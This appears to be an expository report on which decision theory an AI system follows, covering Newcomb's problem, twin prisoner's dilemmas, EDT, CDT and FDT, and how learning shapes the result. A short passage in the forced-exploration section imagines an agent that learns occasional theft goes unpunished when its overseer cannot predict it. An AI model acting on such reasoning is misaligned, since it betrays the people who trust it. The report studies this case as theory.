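# Which Decision Theory Does an AI Follow? Building One In, Letting One Emerge, and Checking the Result

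## The problem and the theories it concerns

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among actions, given its beliefs and goals. The leading theories recommend the same action in most situations. Their recommendations differ when an agent's choice is evidence about something the choice does not cause, for instance when somebody has predicted the choice, or when an exact copy of the agent faces the same choice in another room. Philosophers call these situations Newcomb-like problems, after a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. They still disagree about what a rational agent would do in them.

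The dispute matters to anyone who builds machines that make decisions. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, separates two questions. The first is "What decision theory do we want an AI to follow?" The second is how to implement a given theory in an AI or, conversely, which theory (if any) describes the behaviour of an existing design. The first question has a large literature, which Oesterheld sets aside to work on the second. This report also addresses the second question.

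Which decision theory is right is a separate question from which one an AI should follow or does follow. Oesterheld notes that even someone who knew the right theory for human beings might want a different one in a machine, partly because each of the two main theories advises an agent to rewrite itself to follow a slightly different theory. We also don't need an opinion about the right theory to ask what a particular program will do when it meets its own copy, since that is a question of fact about the program.

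### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes, one transparent and one opaque. It can take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already examined the agent, forecast its choice, filled the boxes and left. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast one-boxing and nothing if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all of this, and it knows that the predictor is right 90% of the time about both one-boxers and two-boxers.

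Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the action *a* with the highest E[U | *a*], the expected utility given that one takes *a*. If utility is simply money, the two values are:

E[U | one-box] = 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

E[U | two-box] = 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So an agent that follows EDT takes one box.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the action with the highest E[U | do(*a*)], the expected utility if something from outside set the action to *a* and left the action's causes alone. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let *p* be the probability, in the agent's own estimate, that the opaque box is full. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents, so *p* is the same for both actions:

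E[U | do(one-box)] = *p* × $1,000,000

E[U | do(two-box)] = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever *p* may be, and an agent that follows CDT takes both boxes.

This conflict arises even when the predictor is far less than 90% accurate. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) shows that EDT favours one-boxing when accuracy exceeds 50.05%, while CDT favours two-boxing at any accuracy. Neal also argues that people could stage a modest version today, with a predictor who sorts participants into categories, such as philosophy graduate students, and looks up how often members of each category have taken one box.

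Both camps accept the ordinary conditional expectation as the correct estimate of the payoff once the agent has acted. As Oesterheld points out, a causal decision theorist who has just asked for both boxes should expect to find the opaque one empty. The camps disagree about whether an agent should use the conditional expectation to choose its action.

### Conditioning and intervening

A causal graph with three nodes shows where the two calculations diverge. An arrow means "causes":

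choice ← disposition → contents of the opaque box

The disposition is whatever state of the agent the predictor examined. It influences what the agent later chooses and, through the predictor, what goes into the box. The choice itself has no causal effect on what is in the box.

Conditioning on a choice means learning that the agent made it and updating every belief that fact bears on. A one-boxing choice suggests a one-boxing disposition, an inference that runs backwards along the left arrow, and the disposition is in turn evidence about the box, along the right arrow. Intervening on a choice means cutting the left arrow and setting the choice directly. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes this as replacing the equation that normally determines the action with a constant. Once the arrow is cut, the choice is no longer evidence about the disposition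 or the box.

Suppose a thousand agents play, and half of them take one box. The predictor correctly predicts 90% of each half, so 450 one-boxers and 50 two-boxers find a full box. Conditioning on one-boxing means looking only at the 500 agents who did it, and they average $900,000. Intervening means waiting until the predictor has left and then forcing all thousand to take one box. Only 500 of the thousand boxes are full, so the average is $500,000. Forcing all thousand to take both boxes would raise the average to $501,000.

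When an action correlates with outcomes only because it causes them, cutting the arrows into the action makes no difference, and the two theories agree. Most everyday decisions are close enough to this condition that nobody needs to ask which theory an agent follows.

### The case for each theory

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an argument for two-boxing that needs almost no theory. A friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or full, because taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one. The agent knows this without hearing the advice, and it seems odd to act against the known advice of a better-informed friend. On this view, EDT wrongly favors acts that are good news over acts that bring about good results.

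The case for one-boxing starts from the fact that one-boxers mostly leave with a million dollars and two-boxers mostly leave with a thousand, as everyone can predict. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. They say that people in Newcomb-like situations may know in advance that the acts EDT recommends have the better return. If money is the only goal, a theory of rational choice that foreseeably leaves its followers poorer needs a justification.

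Causal decision theorists say two-boxers end up poorer because they never had a million in front of them to take. As Lewis puts it in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, describes the disagreement as one over which long run to compare. A one-boxer who plays many times averages $900,000, and a two-boxer averages $101,000. But two-boxing does better if the boxes are held fixed. The one-boxer found a full box nine times in ten, and two-boxing with the same boxes would have averaged $901,000. With the two-boxer's boxes, one-boxing would have averaged only $100,000. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, adds that for almost any two theories, someone can construct cases where one does better on average than the other. He gives an example with choices made in sequence, where EDT predictably does worse than CDT.

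Lewis, a committed two-boxer, looked for an argument that one-boxers would have to accept on their own terms. The most obvious one failed, and he conceded a "standoff". The implementation question requires only that both positions be coherent, since a designer could then end up with a machine of either kind.

### A third theory, and the difference between actions and policies

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a more recent theory, functional decision theory (FDT). An agent that follows FDT chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, yet if one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, because both compute the same function. A good predictor and the agent are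 related in roughly the same way. In FDT's causal graph, the agent intervenes on a node for the output of its decision procedure, which has arrows to both the choice and the prediction. With the 90% predictor, this gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for two, so the agent takes one box. The theory's weak point is how to construct the graph. Pearl gave an account of how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for arrows that represent logical dependence.

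The smoking lesion problem shows that FDT differs from EDT. In this imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking. In the version in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −10, and the chance of cancer is 80% given that one smokes and 20% given that one does not. The conditional expectation is then −7 for smoking and −2 for abstaining, so EDT appears to recommend giving up a harmless pleasure. CDT recommends smoking. FDT does too, because a lesion does not compute or predict anyone's decision.

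Defenders of EDT answer by appealing to screening off. A fact screens off an action from an outcome when, for someone who knows the fact, the action is no further evidence about the outcome. If the lesion works by producing a desire to smoke, an agent who notices the desire already has evidence that it has the lesion, and smoking adds no more. The chance of cancer is then some number *c* whether or not the agent smokes, so smoking is worth 1 − 10*c*, abstaining is worth −10*c*, and EDT recommends smoking too. The same could happen in Newcomb's problem if the agent could inspect the disposition that the predictor read. What an agent knows about itself can therefore change what EDT recommends, and programs may come to know a good deal about themselves.

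All three theories can also apply to either actions or policies. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that maps situations to actions, and an action is a single choice drawn from it. The distinction matters in a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares discuss. The predictor puts in the million only if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent that sees the million and then picks an action gets $1,001,000 by taking everything and $1,000,000 by leaving the $1,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking everything. If the agent instead picks a policy before the predictor arrives, and the predictor is again 90% accurate, the policy of leaving the $1,000 when the million is there and taking it otherwise has an expected payoff of $900,100. Always taking everything has an expected payoff of $101,000, so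 both theories recommend the first policy.

Learning systems usually work at the level of policies, and so do their designers. Oesterheld observes that reinforcement learning algorithms, which adjust behaviour according to numerical rewards, tend to select policies because the value of one action often depends on what the agent will do afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* allows that a causal decision theorist may think it rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time, but irrational to one-box. Someone who writes a program before anyone has predicted its behaviour can cultivate that disposition in it.

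### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Newcomb's predictor is an exotic figure, but a copy can do the same job. In the twin prisoner's dilemma an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself, and neither can communicate with the other. The research note *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* uses these payoffs, with the agent's points first:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
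|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Agent defects | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

In effect, each player decides whether to give up one point so that the other receives two. If *q* is the probability that the copy cooperates, and the agent's choice has no effect on *q*, cooperating has an expected value of 2*q* − 1 points and defecting has an expected value of 2*q*. CDT therefore recommends defection for every *q*. If the copy is certain to choose as the agent does, either both cooperate or both defect, so EDT recommends cooperation, which yields 1 point instead of 0. FDT also recommends cooperation, because the same decision procedure produces both choices.

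Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, showed that the prisoners' dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. He changes one part of Newcomb's story at a time. The essential feature of that story is that the million depends on a prediction the agent cannot influence. But the million need only depend on some process that could have been used to predict the choice, even if nobody makes the prediction. The best such process is a simulation, in which a replica of the agent faces a replica of the situation. The other prisoner, if similar enough to the agent, is such a replica.

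With the payoffs in the table, the extra point for defecting corresponds to the $1,000, because the agent gets it whatever the copy does. The two points that depend on the copy's cooperation correspond to the $1,000,000. Lewis also derived that EDT and CDT conflict only when the replica's reliability exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the small prize divided by the large one. For Newcomb's problem that threshold is 50.05%. In the twin dilemma *r* is one half, so the copy has to match the agent's choice more than 75% of the time.

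This threshold has some bite for language models, which normally pick their words at random from a probability distribution. Two copies can share a policy and still act differently. Suppose the shared policy is to cooperate with probability *c*. Each copy then expects exactly *c* points, so the best policy to share is to cooperate always. For a single action the answer depends on what the agent knows. Take an agent that thinks *c* is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1. If it finds itself cooperating, 0.9 becomes the likelier value, and the chance that its copy cooperates is 82%; if it finds itself defecting, the chance is 18%. Cooperating is worth 0.64 by EDT's calculation and defecting 0.36. But if the agent already knows that *c* is 0.9, the policy screens off the action. The copy cooperates with probability 0.9 either way, defecting is worth 1.8 against 0.8, and EDT now sides with CDT. (Philosophers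 call a policy ratifiable when every action it selects is best given that one is following it, a notion that returns with reinforcement learners.)

### Why software meets these problems

Programs can face situations like Newcomb's problem. Neal quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, as writing that the problem involves a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face, and that may be right about people. But anyone with access to a program's code can copy it, read it to work out what it will do, or run it in advance on the input it is about to receive. Lewis had already listed "a pattern of bits in a computer" among the things that could serve as a replica, and Oesterheld writes that for successful software "the existence of many copies is the norm".

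Oesterheld added in 2019 that copies of then-current software might interact only in rigid, pre-programmed ways. Researchers have since put language models into the dilemma. In one prompt from *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, the model Kimi K2.6 runs a stall at a one-day fair and must either hold its price or slash it. It is told that the rival vendor is another instance with the same weights, reading the same sheet.

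Copies and simulations also complicate the theories. Oesterheld notes that the choices of two copies remain linked even for someone who knows their shared source code. In an ordinary causal graph, knowing this common cause should screen off one copy's choice from the other's. It does not, because someone can know the code without having worked out what it will output. One repair is to add a node for the shared algorithm's output as a cause of both choices, which may change CDT's advice.

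Simulation can change what CDT recommends even without such a repair. Neal argues that near-perfect prediction of a person would require simulating their thoughts, and that a participant could not then tell whether they were the original or the simulation. A simulated participant's choice causes the contents of the box. Suppose the participant assigns probability *s* to being the simulation and cares about the money the original will receive. One-boxing then gains $1,000,000 with probability *s* and loses $1,000 otherwise, so CDT recommends it once *s* exceeds about one in a thousand. One-boxing is therefore weak evidence that a program follows EDT, unless one also knows what the program believes about its situation.

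### How a theory gets into a system

A programmer can write a decision theory into a system, with code that computes E[U | *a*] or E[U | do(*a*)] for each action and selects the action with the largest value. Anyone who reads the code can then see which theory it uses. The program still needs a model of the world, however, and that model may be wrong or may leave out the copy.

A theory can also emerge from a mechanism that nobody designed with decision theory in mind, such as a learning algorithm that repeats whatever has earned reward, or a market whose prices determine a decision. Neither has explicit rules about causes or evidence, but each will still make a choice when it faces a predictor, and that choice may or may not match what one of the theories recommends.

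The decision theory an AI follows may also come from whoever scores its actions. Many AI systems choose actions to get high scores from an overseer, the person or program that supplies the reward. If the overseer uses E[U | do(*a*)] to estimate how good an action was, an agent that seeks high scores may behave as CDT recommends, however the agent itself reasons. Oesterheld proves when this happens.

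These routes can combine in one machine, so the code alone may not be enough to tell which theory the machine follows. It is more useful to define the theory an agent effectively follows as the one whose recommendations match its behaviour across a stated class of problems, whether or not anyone wrote the theory down. The class has to include problems on which the theories disagree. EDT, CDT and FDT all recommend studying for exams and bringing an umbrella when it looks like rain, so a program that does both could be following any of the three.

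## Agents with the decision rule written into their code

The most direct way to make an agent follow a given decision theory is to write the theory into its code. The program calculates the expected utility of each available action and performs the action with the highest value, and anyone who reads the code can see which formula it uses. But the formula relies on a model of the world, and each theory needs a different kind of model. Much of the agent's behavior depends on that model.

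### What the programmer has to supply

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, write the rules of EDT and CDT side by side. A hidden state *s*, such as whether the opaque box is full, may influence both the agent's action *a* and the outcome *e*. The two theories then predict the outcome as follows, summing over the possible hidden states:

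EDT: P(*e* | *a*) = Σ P(*e* | *s*, *a*) × P(*s* | *a*)

CDT: P(*e* | do(*a*)) = Σ P(*e* | *s*, *a*) × P(*s*)

Only the last factor differs. EDT revises the probability of the hidden state in the light of the action, and CDT leaves it alone.

For EDT, the programmer must supply a probability distribution that covers the agent's own action as well as everything else. Computing P(*e* | *a*) means dividing by P(*a*), so the expected utility of an action with probability zero is undefined. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the model to give every action a positive probability, and accept that this will not match the agent's actual policy, which is deterministic. The data for such a model are fairly easy to collect. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, note that one can watch similar agents face the same problem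 and record what they observed, did and received.

CDT needs a causal graph with a node to intervene on, and observation alone is not enough to provide one. MacDermott and colleagues suggest randomly assigning actions to similar agents, with the experimenter outside the system so that no predictor could have foreseen the assignment. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, object that CDT doesn't specify how to draw the graph. An accurate description of a computer contains a great many transistors but no node labelled "the agent's action". Somebody has to group many components into a single node, and that simplification may discard things that matter. For example, if some decisions take so much computation that the machine overheats, a graph without the transistors may miss this effect.

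The choice of hidden state matters even more. Suppose a programmer models Newcomb's problem without a hidden state, and writes only that the opaque box is full 90% of the time after one-boxing and 10% of the time after two-boxing. The observable frequencies are the same as before, but CDT now has no hidden state to hold fixed, so P(*e* | do(*a*)) equals P(*e* | *a*) and the CDT agent takes one box. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that moving uncertainty from the hidden state into chance leaves EDT's choices unchanged but can change CDT's. They know of no general principle for deciding where the uncertainty belongs.

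FDT requires a stranger kind of reasoning, about what would follow if a procedure gave an output that it does not give. For a deterministic program, that output is logically impossible, so the question is much like asking what else would be true if 7 were even. Soares and Fallenstein describe two attempts at an answer, both for updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. One uses a graph like FDT's, with a node for the algorithm's output. Whoever draws the graph must recognise every copy of the algorithm, including copies in other programming languages, and must also work out where to put an opponent who does what the agent does 80% of the time. The other attempt has the program search for proofs of sentences of the form "if my algorithm outputs this policy, the outcome is that". No one then has to find the copies by hand, because a proof would identify them. This method has its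 own problems, discussed below.

### Actions in sequence

Real programs act more than once. Everitt and colleagues extend both theories to an agent that alternates between acting and observing over a fixed lifetime, and that plans by working backwards from the end. EDT then has two versions. An action-evidential agent predicts its next observation from the history so far and its next action. A policy-evidential agent also conditions on everything it plans to do later. Everitt and colleagues describe the two kinds of evidence as "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am". CDT has only one version, because intervening on a later action provides no evidence about anything earlier. They prove that intervening on the whole policy gives the same predictions as intervening on the next action.

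Their example of the split involves a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats and infects half of all agents. An agent may begin by seeing a doctor, which lowers its utility by 4 and removes any infection. A healthy agent that skips the doctor always meets a kitten. An infected agent that skips the doctor always falls ill, but with probability 0.2 it meets a kitten first. Illness lowers utility by 10, and petting the kitten raises it by 1. In the agent's model, infected agents who meet the kitten pet it 80% of the time and healthy ones 20%.

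Both evidential agents would avoid petting the kitten, because petting it would be evidence that they are in poor health. They differ on whether to see the doctor.

- The action-evidential agent gives itself a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of falling ill at once. In the other 60% of cases it meets the kitten and does not pet it, after which the chance that it has the parasite is only 1 in 21. Skipping the doctor is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21), or about −4.3. The doctor costs 4, so it goes.
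- The policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet as evidence from the start. The chance of immediate illness drops to 10/31, about 32%, and skipping the doctor is worth −110/31, or about −3.5. It stays at home.

A CDT agent would pet the kitten. It values skipping the doctor at 0.5 × (−10) + 0.6 × 1 = −4.4, and goes.

The 32% figure depends heavily on how the formalism counts choices. It makes every agent act twice, so an agent that has already fallen ill still makes a meaningless second choice, which agrees with the plan half the time. This halves the weight of the cases of immediate illness. Without that second choice, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.1 and the policy-evidential agent would also go to the doctor, because infected agents mostly never meet a kitten and so never do anything that conflicts with the plan. If the programmer instead conditions on the agent being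 disposed not to pet kittens, the chance of infection falls to 20%, skipping is worth −2, and the agent stays at home again. A programmer who wants the agent to condition on its policy must therefore still specify exactly what that means.

Sequences of decisions also make it harder to infer an agent's decision rule from its behaviour. In one of Everitt and colleagues' variants of Newcomb's problem, the agent can pay $300,000, before the prediction, for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. With a predictor that errs 1% of the time, the CDT agent signs and takes one box, because it expects $700,000 with the contract and $501,000 without. An agent able to edit its own code could get the same result for less money. Both evidential agents refuse the contract because they expect $990,000 without it. In another variant, the agent can look into the opaque box for free before choosing.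 Both evidential agents decline, because they would take both boxes after looking. The action-evidential agent therefore expects $501,000 from looking and the policy-evidential agent expects $11,000, while both expect $990,000 from taking one box without looking.

### Where in the graph to intervene

MacDermott and colleagues use mechanised causal graphs to classify decision theories. In such a graph, each ordinary variable has an extra parent, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its other causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, the decision rule has one arrow to the decision and another to the prediction's mechanism, which in turn has an arrow to the prediction. The decision rule is a precise version of the vague "disposition" in the earlier graph.

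The classification depends on two choices. The agent can condition on a node, intervene on it in a graph of physical causes, or intervene on it in a graph whose arrows also stand for logical dependence. It can also either evaluate its decision in the light of what it has observed, or evaluate its decision rule and ignore the observation. MacDermott and colleagues call the latter kind of theory "updateless". That gives six theories, with these verdicts:

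| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT and FDT use the same formula, the expected utility of an intervention on the decision rule, but they disagree about whether the intervention also changes the twin. In updateless CDT, it changes the result of compiling the source code on this one machine, so the twin stays the same. In FDT, it changes how the code compiles everywhere, so the twin changes too. A programmer who writes "do" into an agent's code still has to specify which of these interventions is meant.

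Updateless EDT gives the same verdicts as FDT in all three problems, and it needs only a model that one can build by watching agents. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. The two seem to differ only on problems such as the smoking lesion, and philosophers question whether those problems are well defined.

The graphs also help to show when a problem is well defined. In some versions of the transparent-box problem, the predictor fills the second box if and only if it forecasts one-boxing. An agent could then adopt the rule "take one box only if the million is missing", which would make any forecast false. The graph of this problem contains a loop, because the prediction influences the decision and the decision fixes the prediction. MacDermott and colleagues propose that accurate predictions should always depend on the decision rule and never on the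 decision. A predictor that forecasts what the agent would do *on seeing a full box* meets this condition, which removes the loop. The principle is useful for writing test problems for software, since a test with a loop has no right answer under any theory.

### An agent that can prove what it will do

So far the programmer has supplied a sensible model. A program that reasons about its own code can end up with a faulty one even if its logic contains no errors. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, shows this with the five-and-ten problem.

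An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants money. It knows its own source code and the code of its small universe, which pays out whatever bill the agent takes. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 I get *x*, and if I take the $10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. This looks safe, yet with enough time to search the agent always takes the $5. The argument goes like this:

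1. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0".
2. Suppose P has a proof. A long enough search finds it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. In that case P is true. The agent does get $5, as the first half requires. The second half begins with something false, that the agent takes the $10, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false premise is true.
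4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's own proof system can establish this much by following steps 2 and 3.
5. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, states that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. So P has a proof, the agent finds it, and it takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the smaller bill because it can prove that the larger one is worth nothing, and the proof works only because the agent takes the smaller bill. More thinking does not help, but looking for short proofs first does in this tiny universe, where the legitimate proof is short. In a universe that is harder to predict, the shortest proof may well be the spurious one.

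The proof-searching procedure that Soares and Fallenstein describe avoids the trap when it reasons about itself. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and takes any action that provably leads to the one under consideration. If it could prove that it won't take some action, it could also prove that the action leads to the best outcome, since a false premise implies anything. It would then take the action and contradict the proof, so no such proof exists if arithmetic is consistent. But the procedure finds an action only if there is a proof of what the action leads to, and there may be none in a world that involves chance. It also goes wrong when it evaluates other programs. Given a program that always outputs "Low", it can prove that the program never outputs "Medium", and may therefore declare "Medium" the best option, ahead of the better "High".

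Probabilities have a similar problem. An agent certain of its own action gives the alternatives probability zero, so EDT's formula divides zero by zero when evaluating them. Adding a little doubt makes the formula computable but doesn't make its answers sensible. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent is nearly sure to take the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Conditional on going right, it is probably insane, so going right looks terrible, and it always goes left for that reason alone. Soares and Fallenstein also use cosmic rays to argue that the main problem with conditioning is that it brings in whatever might have made the agent act that way, more than that the result is sometimes undefined.

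Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, proves that in some problems an agent can't reliably follow EDT's formula, even if it is uncertain what it will choose. Hoang separates the part of the agent that forms beliefs from the part that decides. The agent must choose one of *n* boxes. A predictor works out how probable the agent itself thinks each choice is, and puts the prize in the first box whose probability is at most 1/*n*, which at least one box always satisfies. The agent knows the procedure, so it knows where the prize is, but it still gives a probability of at least 1 − 1/*n* to picking a different box. If its probability of picking the prize box rose above 1/*n*, the prize would be in another box. Hoang infers that choosing the action with the best conditional expectation is a property that a program may have in some problems and lack in others,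 and that no algorithm can guarantee it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, is exempt from the theorem only because its framework excludes rewards that depend on the agent's beliefs about its own choice.

### Forced exploration

Demski and Garrabrant consider a remedy from machine learning called epsilon-exploration, in which the agent occasionally takes each action regardless of what its calculations recommend. For example, the agent can switch to a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do. It must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about ordinary ones. If the agent faces similar problems often enough, it then learns from experience that taking the $10 pays $10.

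This remedy can mislead the agent, because exploration shows what happens when it takes an action *unpredictably*, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants somebody who would not steal. A rare, random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it or sees no point in punishing a one-off. The agent could then conclude from its data that stealing is worthwhile, even though it would lose the job if it stole regularly.

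Random exploration resembles the experiment that MacDermott and colleagues prescribe for building a CDT model, and it can similarly lead an agent programmed with EDT's formula to estimate CDT's values. Take an agent that plays Newcomb's problem many times and estimates E[U | *a*] by averaging its recent winnings from each action. The predictor forecasts the agent's ordinary choice with 90% accuracy but cannot foresee exploration. While the agent ordinarily takes one box, it averages $900,000. When it occasionally explores by taking both, the opaque box is still full 90% of the time, so it averages $901,000. If it ordinarily takes both boxes, it averages $101,000, and its occasional one-boxing averages $100,000. Two-boxing has the higher average in each case, so it is the only habit that the agent's own data support.

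### Kosoy's objection

The last example suggests that we can't predict what a rule will do without knowing how the agent got its model. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy goes further in the comments on Finnveden's (2019) blog post *Formalising decision theory is hard*. Finnveden had argued that the named theories are only clusters of ideas, each with several possible formalisations, and that agreeing about the toy problems is only a beginning. Kosoy thinks the whole approach is confused because it treats learning a model and choosing an action given the model as separate problems, and then ignores the learning. In her view, a type of model, such as a causal graph, has meaning only together with an algorithm for learning models of that type.

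Kosoy's main example is Newcomb's problem played over many rounds. A realistic agent needs repetition to learn that the predictor is reliable, and any reinforcement learner that plays repeatedly will learn to take one box because that earns more money. Yet such a learner looks like a CDT agent, since it treats its actions as having no causes and its observations as consequences of those actions. It takes one box because its *learned* model says that the choice causes the money to appear, which is physically false but fits all the data.

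This result differs from that of the exploring agent above, which ended up taking both boxes, because the predictors differ. Kosoy's predictor forecasts every choice correctly, including the exploratory ones. Kosoy notes later in the exchange that perfect prediction requires either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits.

Kosoy's second example is a problem on which EDT does badly. In Soares and Fallenstein's version, an agent believes there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the agent perfectly and knows whether the scandal is real, sends a demand for $100 million if and only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is one and the agent won't. On receiving the demand, an EDT agent reasons that paying means there is no scandal, and pays. Agents that pay lose about $100.2 million on average,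 compared with $0.6 million for agents that refuse.

A learner could make the same mistake, because the hypothesis "if I pay, there is no scandal" fits everything it will ever observe. Kosoy's solution uses incomplete models, which are hypotheses that predict some things and leave others open. This idea later developed into infra-Bayesianism. The learner judges each hypothesis only by the payoff it guarantees. Under "the scandal has a 0.4% chance whatever I do", a learner that refuses to pay is guaranteed to lose no more than $0.6 million on average. "If I pay, there is no scandal" leaves open whether the demand will arrive at all, so under that hypothesis the learner could still lose $150 million. The learner therefore acts on the 0.4% hypothesis and refuses.

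This method can't handle some problems. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor treats an agent according to what the agent would have done if events had gone differently, and Kosoy doubts that any agent could learn this from observation. An agent that could commit in advance could test the predictor's rule, and the method would then be able to handle the problem.

Abram Demski, replying in the same thread, agreed that learning and deciding belong together but disputed how much this resolves. An agent that can commit itself might make a foolish commitment before it knows much, and be stuck with it. Kosoy answered that commitments should expire. Demski then raised the case of a predictor much slower than the agent. If the agent settles on two-boxing, a model in which one-boxing brings the money looks attractive, and if it settles on one-boxing, a model in which the predictor ignores its choice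 looks attractive, so it might never settle on either. Kosoy replied that the agent comes to take one box against a predictor that learns from its past choices, and both boxes against one that analyses its source code and ignores its choices.

Kosoy and Demski disagreed about agents that care little for the future. If meetings with the predictor are far apart, such an agent may value the extra money now more than a full box next time. Kosoy said that it should then take both boxes, since those are its preferences. Demski replied that it would still have done better, even in the first round, as the sort of agent that predictably takes one box, and that the same is true of any agent facing its last such problem. Demski suggested letting the agent spend part of its thinking time on smaller practice problems, where it could learn that it sometimes helps to decide early, while a slow predictor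 can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy found this "sort of reasonable" and sketched a learner that would do it. Another commenter, Chris Leong, defended the ordinary approach of modeling learning and deciding as separate. Leong argued that one can use such a model without believing that they are separate, just as one can use calculus to find the volume of a sphere without believing that space is infinitely divisible.

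Leong's defence works when someone gives the agent a good model. It works less well for predicting what a learning agent will do, and there Kosoy's examples seem to me hard to answer. But those examples depend on repetition. An agent that meets its copy once, with no history of such meetings, has to generalise from cases it considers similar, and we can't tell from either the rule or the learning theory in this exchange which cases those will be.

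### How far the written rule fixes behaviour

Sjölander's equations make an agent's action a function of two variables, its decision theory and its subjective model. If a programmer supplies the model and it doesn't change, the code determines what the agent will do. But if the agent learns its model, two programs with different decision rules can behave identically.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that learn a single model to predict both what they will observe and what they themselves will do, and that plan with the action-evidential rule. The team, most of whom work at Google, chose this rule over CDT partly because it allows new ways to reach cooperation. They also note that current foundation models estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily allow causal interventions. Unlike ordinary learners, which update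 their beliefs about the world only on what they observe, these agents also update on their own actions, so an agent that cooperates becomes more confident that it lives in a world where similar agents cooperate.

Yet Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional agent, with no evidential reasoning in it, can be built to behave in the same way. Its designer gives it a single hypothesis about its environment, that outcomes follow actions with exactly the probabilities the evidential agent computes. They regard this as a trick that hides a real difference, because the conventional agent is certain of its environment and the evidential one is not, which matters if the agent explores to reduce its uncertainty. The difference does not affect the choice against a twin, where both agents cooperate.

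A written rule also doesn't ensure that the agent learns what its actions do. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant of AIXI that applies the action-evidential rule to a very general learned joint model of actions and observations. They put it in one of the simplest possible environments, where each reward equals the action just taken, and prove that for some sequences of actions the model never reliably learns this. Rescaling the model's predictions so that they sum to one fixes the failure in every deterministic environment. The sequences that cause the failure are ones an adversary would pick, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one itself.

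For a learning agent, the written rule determines which quantity the agent maximises, and experience determines its estimates of that quantity. An agent with EDT's formula can learn to take both boxes if its data come from exploration that the predictor could not foresee. An agent that treats its actions as uncaused, as CDT does, can learn to take one box if the predictor foresaw every choice the agent learned from. Forecasting either agent's behaviour therefore requires knowing both its code and what the predictors in its training could foresee.

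## Agents that repeat whatever has paid off before

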